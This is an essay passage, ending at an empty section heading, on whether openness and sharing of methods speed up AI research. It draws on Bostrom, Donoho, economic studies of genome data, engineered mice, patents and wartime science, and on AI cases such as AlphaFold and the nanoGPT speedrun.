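Sharing speeds research through a repeating cycle. One team releases a result, and others can reproduce it without having to develop it themselves. More people can then vary the method or combine it with something else. A shared test shows which changes help, and teams release the best of them as new results.

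### Where the cycle can fail

A release may leave out information that others need. *Reproducibility in Research* (Crick, Hall and Ishtiaq, 2015) notes that using a published method in new code often takes local knowledge that is missing from the paper. Models released with open weights have a similar problem. The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht pointed out in *Metascience of pull requests* (2025) that people who fine-tune such a model can learn only so much, because they don't know what text it was trained on. If the model then solves a problem, they can't be sure whether their method helped or the model had already seen the answer.

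Even when researchers share all their code and data, others may not be able to run the code. *Rebooting reproducibility*, by Whitehouse, Clark and Tsang, gives the example of having to rebuild the exact software versions the original work relied on, which gets harder as the work gets more complex.

Sharing code helps researchers avoid duplicating work, but people who start from the same code tend to explore the same ideas. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared open-source projects to coral reefs, which grow by small additions. He thought such projects might settle for the nearest improvement instead of searching for the best overall design.

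Shared tests can reward the wrong work. A machine-learning benchmark ranks models by their results on data kept out of training. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, cites critics who argue that this narrows research goals and rewards gaming, and that researchers eventually fit their models to the test itself.

Comparisons can also mislead when researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. WildML's *Replication Issues in AI research* describes a study of metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two things are. When researchers rebuilt the methods and tested them on equal terms, those from 2006 and 2019 performed about equally well. *Running fast standing still* reports that the LSTM design of 1997 beat newer language models once researchers had adjusted its settings. Years of published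 work had brought little improvement, although publication also allowed other people to discover this.

### How much time pooled ideas could save

Bostrom included a small model of research in a footnote. Suppose an AI needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular one at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers who share everything with each other will have found a given idea after y years with probability

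q = 1 − e<sup>−rny</sup>,

and will have found all k ideas with probability q<sup>k</sup>. Bostrom used this to compare the chances of large and small groups, and warned that it was too simple to be realistic.

The table uses the same formula to compare ten secretive laboratories with ten that share everything. It shows how long it takes to reach a 50% chance that at least one laboratory has all the ideas, assuming that each laboratory working alone would take ten years on average to find any given idea.

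| Ideas needed | Ten laboratories in secret | Ten laboratories sharing | Speed-up from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.7 years | none |
| 2 | 3.0 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 8.7 years | 2.0 years | 4.3 times |
| 10 | 14.4 years | 2.7 years | 5.3 times |

The value of openness depends partly on how many new ideas are still needed, which is the question at issue in the dispute about scale. If only one idea is missing, sharing saves no time, because whoever finds it can finish alone. If several are missing, the laboratories may collectively have found them all long before any single laboratory has the full set.

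The table exaggerates the benefit for several reasons. Secretive laboratories still learn from each other, since staff change jobs and take ideas with them. Researchers need time to understand and test a new idea, and testing may have to wait for a large computer. The table also assumes that the laboratories would do just as much research if they had to give away the results.

### Donoho's three practices

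In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) argued that AI had advanced so quickly because its researchers had reached "frictionless reproducibility", in which anyone can rerun and modify someone else's experiment within minutes. Under the older standard, researchers released some of their code and data, and readers had to work out the rest. Readers often failed because steps were undocumented, so experienced researchers learned to distrust other groups' results.

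Frictionless reproducibility requires shared data, code that reruns the entire computation, and public challenges. A challenge sets a task on a common dataset, scores every entry in the same way and posts the scores on a leaderboard. Donoho explained why he thought all three were needed by describing what happens when one is missing:

| Missing practice | What researchers can't do | Example |
|---|---|---|
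| Shared data | Test their methods on the same data | Clinical research with private patient records |
| Shared code | Build on the winner's method | The $1 million Netflix contest, which ended in 2009 |
| Public challenge | Compete on one agreed task and score | Open-ended exploration of a dataset |

He was reluctant to accept that challenges were essential, but he came to believe that a single number gives people a clear target to beat and a reason to reproduce each other's work. A researcher can release everything and still have no effect if nobody uses it.

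Donoho saw how quickly a tool could spread while working with a biologist on gene-activity data. At one meeting, they questioned whether they could trust a new software package called Seurat. A few meetings later, the biologist told him that nobody would take their results seriously without it. Donoho studied some of the competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to use. Easy-to-use tools speed up research, but a convenient method can also displace a better one. Donoho acknowledged this risk in AI, where he suspected that researchers neglected older methods partly because deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) had more polished shared code.

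Donoho's boldest claim was that the sharing practices mattered more than deep learning itself. He thought that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, or transformers in 2017, other methods could have produced many equally striking improvements. Challenges had already brought large gains in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech with older technology. He also drew on later work on AlexNet, the neural network that started the rush into deep learning by winning a 2012 image-recognition contest. In his view, we now know that a different and much more efficient design could have done equally well in that contest.

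This shows at most that AlexNet was replaceable in 2012, not that some other method would have kept improving for the next decade. If Gundlach's extrapolation is right, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM had grown to several hundredfold by 2023, so it mattered which method researchers shared. Donoho could reply that LSTMs would have improved too if thousands of people had spent those years working on them.

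### Whether sharing or compute explains the pace

Donoho estimated that the world's computing capacity had grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones appeared, and that new chips and software had added another 1,000-fold increase for scientific work. He accepted that "brutal scaling" had worked for ten years, but called it a bet that had succeeded through "amazing luck".

AI researchers therefore gained easy sharing and vastly more compute at about the same time. Donoho's table lists what researchers can't do without each practice, but it doesn't measure how much slower they become. It also doesn't separate the effects of sharing from those of money. AI received far more investment than most fields, as Donoho said when he argued that the same spending would have improved other methods.

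In 2023 he expected scaling to bring smaller gains over the next decade, because training costs could not rise another hundredfold or thousandfold. He also expected open researchers to narrow the gap with the big companies. So far, scaling has done better than he expected, since OpenAI's largest training run produced Astra. But he may still be right that another hundredfold increase would cost too much.

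*Harvard Data Science Review* published 16 responses to the article. In one, *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) agreed that sharing speeds up research. He noted that people usually credit new algorithms, big data and fast parallel computing, and treated sharing as the social setting in which those advanced. He thought sharing had helped progress, but had also spread ideas "that would have been developed anyway". Spreading an idea early saves time for everyone who uses it, but may not mean the idea was discovered any sooner.

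Gelman also warned that reproducible research can still be bad research. He described a computer-science laboratory in which every student must present several breakthroughs a year. The lab can't be making that many, so its members are under pressure to tune a method to one problem and leave out the details. Requiring them to share code would help, but they would still be expected to produce something new constantly.

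In *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), Gelman reposted an exchange with the computer scientist Jessica Hullman. She credited machine learning's testing practices with much of its success, but found it hard to tell how much of the progress came from fitting models to standard benchmarks. She had just seen a graph showing that models' proven resistance to deliberately misleading inputs had hardly improved in seven or eight years. A reader replied that Donoho was naive about incentives, because companies keep code secret when they expect to gain more from secrecy than sharing.

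Recht, who also responded to Donoho's article, agrees that easy reproduction has served machine learning well. But he complained in 2025 that many people around the field seemed more interested in inventing statistical tests than in finding out why the practice works. The case for Donoho's thesis still rests largely on the judgement of people who have watched the process he describes.

### Why openness could reduce investment

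Bostrom separated the effects of openness by how long they take to appear. In the short term, releasing existing code and methods lets more people use them, at almost no extra cost. He expected this effect to be small because AI companies were already publishing so much of their work in 2016. The effect would be larger today if companies now keep more of their work secret.

In the longer term, openness can also change how much research companies fund. A company that can't keep an idea to itself may earn too little from it to justify the cost of finding it. Bostrom weighed this against the savings from less duplicated work and fewer patent disputes, and concluded that openness could either speed or slow research overall.

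Companies would still have some reasons to invest in research even if they all had to publish their findings. Doing research builds a company's *absorptive capacity*, the skill it needs to understand and use other people's discoveries. Copying also takes time, so the inventor has a head start.

Another reason is that the inventor may own a *complementary asset*, something the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. It profits from its own deposits even if competitors copy the technique. In AI, a large computing cluster could be such an asset, especially for methods whose benefits grow with scale. Owners of large clusters would then have a reason to keep doing research, but they would also gain the most from everyone else's publications, which was the concern about Google in the 2018 OpenAI email.

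Publication also helps laboratories recruit. Researchers like to show their skill to colleagues and future employers, and Bostrom thought the most talented young researchers had the most to gain from doing so. A laboratory that forbids publication may therefore have to pay more or accept weaker applicants. Sutskever also gave recruitment as a reason for sharing when OpenAI was new.

Bostrom was more optimistic about one laboratory choosing to be open than about a law or social norm requiring all of them to be. If only one laboratory publishes, its competitors can still profit from their own secrets, so they have more reason to keep investing. He thought one laboratory's openness would probably speed up AI somewhat, especially if it shared theory or better research methods instead of a product that competed with commercial ones. But he also cited an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which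 free innovation sometimes displaces so much commercial research that growth slows.

His reasoning about a single laboratory assumed that any income it gave up would otherwise have been spent on something unrelated to technology. That assumption is a poor fit for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on research compute. If publishing its methods reduced its income, the company might have to run fewer or smaller experiments, and the field could lose some of the time that publication saved.

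### Whether faster is better

Bostrom treated the value of speed as a separate question. He expected faster progress to be good on balance in the near and medium term, mainly because of its economic benefits. For very advanced AI, he thought the value of speed depended partly on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could gain much if such a system arrived sooner and greatly extended lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe, and faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control the system.

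But Bostrom expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on speed, and he worried more about its effect on competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the lead. Adding safeguards to a finished system might take another six months, or make it run 100 times slower. A developer with a long lead could accept that, but one with close rivals might be overtaken by someone less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards. OpenAI's open-ended training pause of September 2026 would be harder to sustain with more rivals close behind.

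Other people worry more about one group controlling the technology. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people justifiably feared concentrating the power to build AGI and decide its values, and that AI safety researchers disagreed about how open the work should be. Musk argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible" with AI, so that no small group had it to themselves.

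Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he doubted that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. If their developers had all started from the same code, the AIs might share the same flaw. Free algorithms also might not spread power evenly, because if hardware were the bottleneck, influence would go to whoever could afford the most computers. Musk's argument is therefore stronger if access to compute is shared as well as methods.

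Bostrom also considered a compromise, in which a laboratory publishes while advanced AI is far away and stops when it gets close. Early results would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing them would do little to make the final race closer. But a laboratory that is free to stop sharing can't convincingly promise to share the most powerful systems. Musk accepted much the same plan from Sutskever in January 2016, only weeks after arguing in public that everyone should have AI.

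## What other sciences show about openness and speed

Donoho and his critics could not compare AI's actual history with one in which researchers shared less. Economists who study other sciences have come closer to an experiment, because a war, court case or government agreement occasionally opens or closes access to some research while leaving access to similar research unchanged. They can estimate the effect of access by comparing how people used each set of research afterwards.

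### Genes that Celera held for up to two years

An open project and a restrictive one raced to sequence the human genome, and Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used the race to measure how much the restrictions held back innovation. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post their data on an open website within 24 hours. The company Celera began sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, when it published an incomplete draft. Anyone could view the draft, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But they could not pass the data on, and a company that wanted to sell a product based on it needed a licence. The restrictions on a gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had covered everything in Celera's draft.

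Drug companies knew in 2001 that the human genome data would soon be free, but they still paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for access. Celera's founder, Craig Venter, said they paid because "they didn't want to wait for it."

Williams compared 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first with 2,851 that the public project released in 2001. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 per public gene. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public genes.

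Celera's terms don't explain all of that gap. The public project had deliberately looked for medically important genes, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for each gene's position in the genome and how much researchers had written about it before 2001. She also looked at how research on individual genes changed when Celera's restrictions ended. The table shows each estimated reduction as a share of the average for all genes.

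| Comparison | Papers | Suspected or confirmed links to a trait | Diagnostic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes and others, allowing only for year of release | 40% fewer | 36% fewer | 38% fewer |
| The same, allowing also for earlier papers and position | 12% fewer | 28% fewer | 22% fewer |
| The same gene with and without restrictions | 45% fewer per year | 22% fewer | not measured |

Williams summed up the effect as a reduction of 20 to 30%, which is a fair middle value for estimates that vary this much.

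Another of her comparisons bears more directly on speed. The public project released 1,047 of Celera's genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier papers did not predict which genes came out later. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year. But the share of genes with a known link to a trait stayed lower in the 2003 group, and in any given year it was about what the 2002 group's share had been a year before. The extra year of restrictions seems to have delayed this knowledge by about a year, and researchers didn't catch up during the years Williams studied.

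In principle, companies could have avoided the loss by buying licences. Williams suggested that negotiations often failed because a company had to reveal its idea to get a licence, and Celera, which developed its own products, could then pursue the idea itself. Academics needed no licence, but some were unsure what the terms allowed. One told Williams she didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

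The same episode also contains evidence for the other side. Celera formed in May 1998 to sequence the genome within three years, and the public project then moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003. Many observers credited Celera for the change. If they were right, a company that hoped to profit from restricted data brought the whole genome forward by about two years, while its restrictions delayed work on 6% of the genes by a year or two. Williams measured only the harm from the restrictions and said that Celera's entry could have been beneficial overall.

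### Engineered mice and living libraries

A second group of studies concerns materials that biologists need for experiments. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two patented methods of engineering mice. Cre-lox switches off a gene in a chosen tissue, and Onco inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer. A university that wanted to use these mice had to report its progress to DuPont every year, limit informal exchanges with other researchers and promise DuPont a share of any commercial product. Very few universities signed. Building a new mouse took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics use both kinds of mice without paying royalties, under a simple standard agreement.

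*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) linked each mouse to the paper that first described it, then counted later citations of that paper. The agreements affected 130 of these papers. The comparison group was 2,041 papers about mice that had always been freely available, mostly "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. The University of Utah had patented the knock-out method but never enforced the patent. Before the agreements, citation trends for papers on DuPont's mice and on knock-out mice were statistically indistinguishable.

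Afterwards, citations to papers on DuPont's mice rose by 30% relative to the level predicted from the other papers. This estimate starts about two years after each agreement, to give researchers time to do the work and publish it. The increase was 22% in the following three years and 43% later on, so the agreements did more than let waiting projects go ahead.

Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior researchers who had not cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while citations by those who had rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. In most lines of research, new topics become rarer as the original paper ages, but the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) shows that papers on DuPont's mice began to attract new subject keywords again after the agreements. A laboratory with a proven project might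 accept DuPont's terms, but few would do so to test an unusual idea that would probably fail.

This is some of the best evidence that access helps people find new ideas as well as spread old ones. The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) also found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, which is relevant to Bostrom's worry that openness reduces investment. But the agreements were aimed at academics, who depend much less than companies on selling what they invent, so a company that pays for its own research might react differently.

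Access can also depend on someone storing research materials. Biological resource centres, which MIT News describes as "living libraries", keep these materials and send them to scientists on request. Better materials are more likely to end up in good centres, so a simple comparison would credit the centres with the quality of the materials. Furman and Stern studied the centres' effect on research in *A Penny for your Quotes?* (2007), and their later paper addressed this problem by looking at materials that moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to their quality. ZEW's *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* explains that they compared changes over time for materials that moved with changes for those that did not. Murray and colleagues cite the work as showing a significant positive effect on later research.

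The centres certify the materials they distribute, so a scientist who orders a cell line can be more confident of getting the right one. The closest equivalent in AI is a maintained dataset or program, which is worth more than files that a team posted once and abandoned.

### Patents on knowledge that was already public

Evidence from patents is much less favourable to the openness claim. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, traced the gene sequences named in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications, then looked at later research and commercial investment in those genes. They found that gene patents had "no quantitatively important effect" on average. Heidi Williams had earlier found a large effect from Celera's restrictions.

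Sampat and Williams had to deal with a bias in the opposite direction from Celera's. Patented genes already looked more valuable before anyone patented them, so they might attract plenty of later research even if the patents discouraged some of it. According to Ouellette (2015), in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*, they got around this by using differences between patent examiners. Some examiners grant more applications than others, so one of two similar applications can succeed while the other fails, depending on who reads them. If the choice of examiner has nothing to do with a gene's promise, a difference in later research must come from the patent.

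The two results probably differ because Celera's contracts and gene patents restrict different things. Anyone can learn what an invention is from its patent, although they may need permission to use it commercially. Celera's customers had to accept conditions before they could get the data. DuPont's mice were patented, but researchers also had to obtain the mice themselves. The gene-patent result therefore doesn't show that secrecy does little harm, because outsiders can't even read about a secret training method.

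Patents can matter more when they belong to a dominant company. In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled a lawsuit that accused it of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. The settlement forced it to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimated that innovation building on those patents rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. The version published in 2020 compared them with exactly matched patents from other owners and found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications.

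A probable reason is that Bell still bought most of its telephone equipment from its own manufacturer, so a competitor with a free licence had few customers. Free methods may help AI start-ups just as unevenly. They could help a lot if a start-up has an application that the leading companies have ignored, but much less if it needs a computing cluster as large as theirs. The settlement applied to inventions that Bell had already paid for, so it can't show whether Bell would have funded the same research if it had expected to give the results away.

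### When the best foreign research disappeared

The First World War interrupted contact between scientists on the two sides, and afterwards the Allied countries boycotted scientists from Germany and the other Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger showed in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that scientists cited recent foreign work less often after 1914. They also found that the vocabulary of paper titles became less similar between countries, another sign that less knowledge was crossing borders.

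One study of science during the First World War compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. The war took money and people away from both groups, so general disruption would not by itself explain a larger fall in one of them. The scientists who had relied on foreign work produced less basic science after 1914. They introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer of their terms later appeared in patents.

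Scientists' productivity fell more when they lost access to better research. Schwarz and his co-authors report that the drop was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. If AI works the same way, a handful of leading laboratories could slow the field by ceasing to publish, even if thousands of other papers still appeared each year.

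This would have been very hard to show without the war. The study's companion VoxEU column points out that scientists who cite the newest research are also more likely to write successful papers, but this might only mean that brilliant people, such as the physicists behind the quantum revolution of the 1920s and 1930s, cite one another.

The break in scientific exchange around the First World War is probably the closest historical case to AI companies ceasing to publish, because scientists lost access to the knowledge itself. But it was sharper than anything in AI. A German chemist in 1920 could not take a job at a laboratory in Paris and bring his methods along, whereas AI researchers often change employers. The war may also have done more harm to the fields that relied most on foreign work, for reasons unrelated to that reliance. Both are reasons to expect a smaller loss in AI than in the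 1920s.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of secret research that moved fast. The US Army set it up in August 1942 and tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, less than three years later. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom knew only what they needed for their own jobs.

Work on the atomic bomb began with a large stock of published physics. James Chadwick announced the neutron in 1932. In January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin published chemical evidence that uranium atoms could split. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result and laboratories in several countries confirmed it. That spring, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris reported that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, so a chain reaction might be possible. Leo Szilard had asked colleagues to keep such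 results quiet, but the Paris group published. In September, Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published a theory of fission that explained why the rare isotope uranium-235 splits so easily.

Physicists were still publishing openly in June 1940, when Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. British physicists protested, and American journals and scientists then began to withhold work on fission. Glenn Seaborg's group identified plutonium early in 1941 but did not publish until 1946. So physicists worked in the open for most of the period before the Army took over, when they were finding out whether a bomb was possible.

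Much of the remaining work was engineering on an enormous scale, although the project still needed some new science. Nobody knew how best to obtain enough bomb material, so the Army paid for several methods of separating uranium and for plutonium reactors at the same time. When measurements in 1944 showed that reactor-made plutonium would not work in the simpler bomb design, Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, reorganised around a different design within weeks. A loose international community could hardly have ordered so many people to change direction that quickly.

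Secrecy doesn't explain the Manhattan Project's speed very well. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that its scientists be able to discuss each other's problems, and they held a regular colloquium to do so. Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young technicians doing calculations there solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them what the work was for. They also learned to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose accounted for only part of the improvement. Germany's wartime uranium project was secret too, and it never built a working reactor.

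Secrecy probably did more to hold back competitors. Szilard and Enrico Fermi did not publish their 1940 finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. German physicists tested impure graphite, judged it unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water for their reactor, although historians disagree about how much this mattered. The Soviet Union used spies to get around American secrecy and tested its first bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway judged that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without them. If he is right, knowing the American design saved the Soviet project two or three years, though it still had to find uranium and build reactors.

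The lesson for AI depends on how much remains to be discovered. If scale is nearly sufficient, AI developers are in roughly the position of nuclear physicists in 1942, who knew the principles and faced a huge construction job, and a well-funded closed organisation might finish fastest. If AI still lacks basic ideas, a better comparison is the period from 1932 to 1940, when physicists published nearly everything. A closed project can also succeed by drawing on decades of earlier open work, as DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold did. We cannot compare either the Manhattan Project or AlphaFold with an open project that had the same money and the same goal.

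### Sharing during a contest or after it

The historical cases compare more access with less. *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) instead tests when people should share. The two economists ran a programming contest on a problem in computational biology, with $18,000 in total prize money and 733 people divided into matched independent groups. One rule let competitors see each other's solutions during the contest, and another let them see the solutions only at the end.

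More people entered the contest, and they put in more effort, when competitors had to wait until the end to share their solutions, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*. A programmer who posts a solution halfway through gives everyone else time to improve on it and win. Bostrom made the same argument about companies, but in this contest only the rule about when to share differed.

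Innovation Growth Lab reports that when participants could see other people's solutions, many looked at large numbers of them, including participants who submitted little or nothing themselves. Scores rose smoothly and eventually clustered around the best level reached, but the group tried fewer approaches. When participants shared solutions only at the end, they explored more widely, but their results were more erratic and much of their work went into approaches that turned out to be poor.

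Participants shared their work under both rules, either during the contest or afterwards, so the experiment doesn't compare openness with secrecy. Sharing during the contest is like open collaboration in AI, and sharing afterwards is like open publication. Innovation Growth Lab suggests that early sharing is probably better when people already know an approach that works, and late sharing when they don't.

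This is a problem for the openness claim that sharing helps most when ideas are missing. The contest suggests that constant sharing could lead everyone to refine the current leading approach, much as Bostrom feared with his coral reefs. The mouse study seems to show the opposite, since better access widened the range of research. But each laboratory used the mice as tools to study its own question, while the programmers all worked on the same problem and had the same score to beat. Releasing a model for people to study may therefore encourage variety, while a live leaderboard with everyone's code attached may reduce it. A short contest for small prizes is weak evidence of how a whole field would behave over ten years, though it is one of the few real experiments on the subject.

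### How far these results carry over to AI

Most of these studies count papers, patents or products. A 30% increase in papers might bring a breakthrough forward by years, or not at all if the extra papers are about something else. The exceptions are more useful for forecasting. Celera's restrictions, for example, seem to have delayed knowledge by about as long as they lasted. If AI laboratories keep a method secret for a year before others discover or copy it, a reasonable first guess is that work depending on it is delayed by up to a year. That is much less than the several years saved in the calculation based on Bostrom's formula, which assumed that secretive laboratories never learn from each other.

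Counting papers can also make a change of subject look like additional research. A laboratory that switches from a knock-out mouse to a newly available Onco mouse adds to the measured benefit without doing any more work. Williams acknowledged that researchers who avoided Celera's genes may likewise have studied others instead, in which case science lost only the difference in value between the projects. AI researchers who can't see a competitor's method also work on something else, and sometimes the alternative is better.

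The cost of experiments is a bigger obstacle. Once biologists had the right mouse or gene sequence, an ordinary laboratory could often afford the next step. Celera charged universities and non-profit institutes $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory for access. A team that had found a link between a gene and a disease might need only weeks or months to develop a diagnostic test. Astra's training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, by Infobae's estimate, so a university group that could read every detail of it would still have no way to try a variation at full size.

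Most of the gains came from newcomers in the mouse study and from young and small companies in the Bell study. These groups are also the least able to pay for a frontier training run. Openness should therefore help AI most with ideas that a small group can test cheaply, such as a better way to select training data or a new kind of reasoning task. It should help less with improvements that depend on scale, because small experiments may not reveal them. How much of the biologists' experience applies to general intelligence depends on which kind of idea is missing, and nobody can know that until the ideas are found.

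## AI research before and after the leading laboratories stopped publishing

Until about 2020, the leading AI laboratories published most of their important methods. By 2024 they disclosed little about how they trained their best models. Spending on compute also rose enormously over those years, so a simple comparison of the two periods can't isolate the effect of secrecy. But we can trace where today's methods came from and how long the later ones stayed secret.

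### Where current methods came from

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, then at Princeton University, released ImageNet, a free collection of labelled photographs. An annual contest began the next year with 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, and every entrant faced the same test. The 2011 winner, allowed five guesses per picture, missed the right category about 26% of the time. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto lowered this error rate to about 15% with AlexNet.

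Training AlexNet took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, so other groups could afford to repeat the experiment and vary it. By 2015 a Microsoft team had brought the error rate on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark below 4%. Its network used residual connections, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This made it practical to train networks with more than 100 layers.

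In June 2017, eight Google researchers published the transformer, which used residual connections, a method from Toronto for keeping training stable, and attention, which researchers at the University of Montreal had introduced for translation in 2014. The Google team went further than the Montreal researchers by relying on attention alone, without an LSTM's running memory.

A year after that, OpenAI announced the first GPT, which used a variant of the transformer that other Google researchers had published in January 2018. The company was building on Google's research within five months of OpenAI's January 2018 email, whose unnamed sender had worried that Google would benefit from OpenAI's papers. Google followed in October with BERT, and made one version the same size as GPT so that readers could compare the two.

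AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, combined public resources with those of a company, DeepMind. Biologists had been adding measured shapes to the public Protein Data Bank since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. Since 1994 they had also run CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. DeepMind won in 2018 with the first version of AlphaFold. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

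University groups had worked on protein structure prediction for more than two decades, using the same public data and contest as DeepMind, without solving the problem, so openness was not enough by itself. DeepMind added a full-time team of researchers and engineers. Training AlphaFold 2 took modest compute, about eleven days on 128 of Google's processor cores. But without the public data, a company would have had to repeat decades of laboratory work.

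DeepMind at first described AlphaFold 2 only in outline. David Baker's group at the University of Washington used that outline to build RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. Both groups published full papers and code in July 2021, about seven months after the CASP14 protein structure prediction contest. AlphaFold 2 then spread to more than 2 million researchers in 190 countries, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

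DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code. By September the start-up Chai Discovery, knowing that the result was possible and roughly how DeepMind had achieved it, had released a model that it said was about as accurate. DeepMind gave academics the AlphaFold 3 code in November.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun shows more precisely how shared improvements add up. Contestants try to train a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets the target at 3.28 or less on a collection of web text. Contestants can change almost anything except the stream of text, and they must submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck. Anyone can start from the current record's code.

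| Date | Record time | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point, based on Andrej Karpathy's free reproduction of GPT-2 |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Jordan and a colleague introduced a new optimiser, Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | A contestant adopted a faster attention tool from the free PyTorch library |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Six people combined several small changes |
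| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Contestants had set 77 records in all |

METR (2026) counted 36 contributors and a 31-fold speed-up over these 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year. That is much faster than general progress in training methods, partly because the starting code lacked techniques that researchers had already published. METR found that ideas taken directly from papers and libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas that contestants adapted from earlier work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented for the speedrun another 1.6 times.

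Those factors multiply, so on a logarithmic scale the inventions account for only about 14% of the progress. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but about a third of later records used one. The speedrun is therefore better evidence that openness speeds up the use of ideas than that it speeds up their discovery. METR also warns that the speedrun's history includes only successes, so nobody knows how much work went into failed ideas.

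The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months. Researchers who read only papers would have missed many of the latest improvements because, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) notes, contestants had published them only in the shared code.

### How Muon reached large models

The parameters in a layer form a grid, or matrix, and the raw adjustment that an optimiser starts from is usually much larger in some directions than in others. Muon makes the sizes more equal. It first scales down the whole adjustment, then applies this formula five times to its size s in each direction:

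s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s<sup>3</sup> + 2.0315s<sup>5</sup>.

Directions that start at 0.1 and 0.01 both finish at about 0.7, which removes the tenfold difference between them. Jordan estimated that models learned about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam, the standard optimiser, while Muon added less than 2% to the running time.

Several groups contributed to it. Google researchers had published a related optimiser called Shampoo in 2018. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse later suggested a way to do part of Shampoo's calculation that needed less computation, and Bernstein sent Jordan a draft of their paper. Jordan tested variations in another speed contest, for image recognition, and then used the result in the nanoGPT speedrun.

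In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published the changes it had made to use Muon in larger models. That July it released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, used Muon for GLM-4.5. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) showed Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano reaching a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, a version of Adam, over about 1 trillion tokens. That run was a demonstration of training software, not a careful comparison of optimisers.

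Jordan acknowledges that many of the other improvements may not work at large scale. He enlarged the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a language test for $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's code. The same version had trained the small model about 3.5 times faster, but was only 2.5 times cheaper for the large one. The two tests measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the version lost some of its advantage as the model grew.

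### What the laboratories stopped publishing

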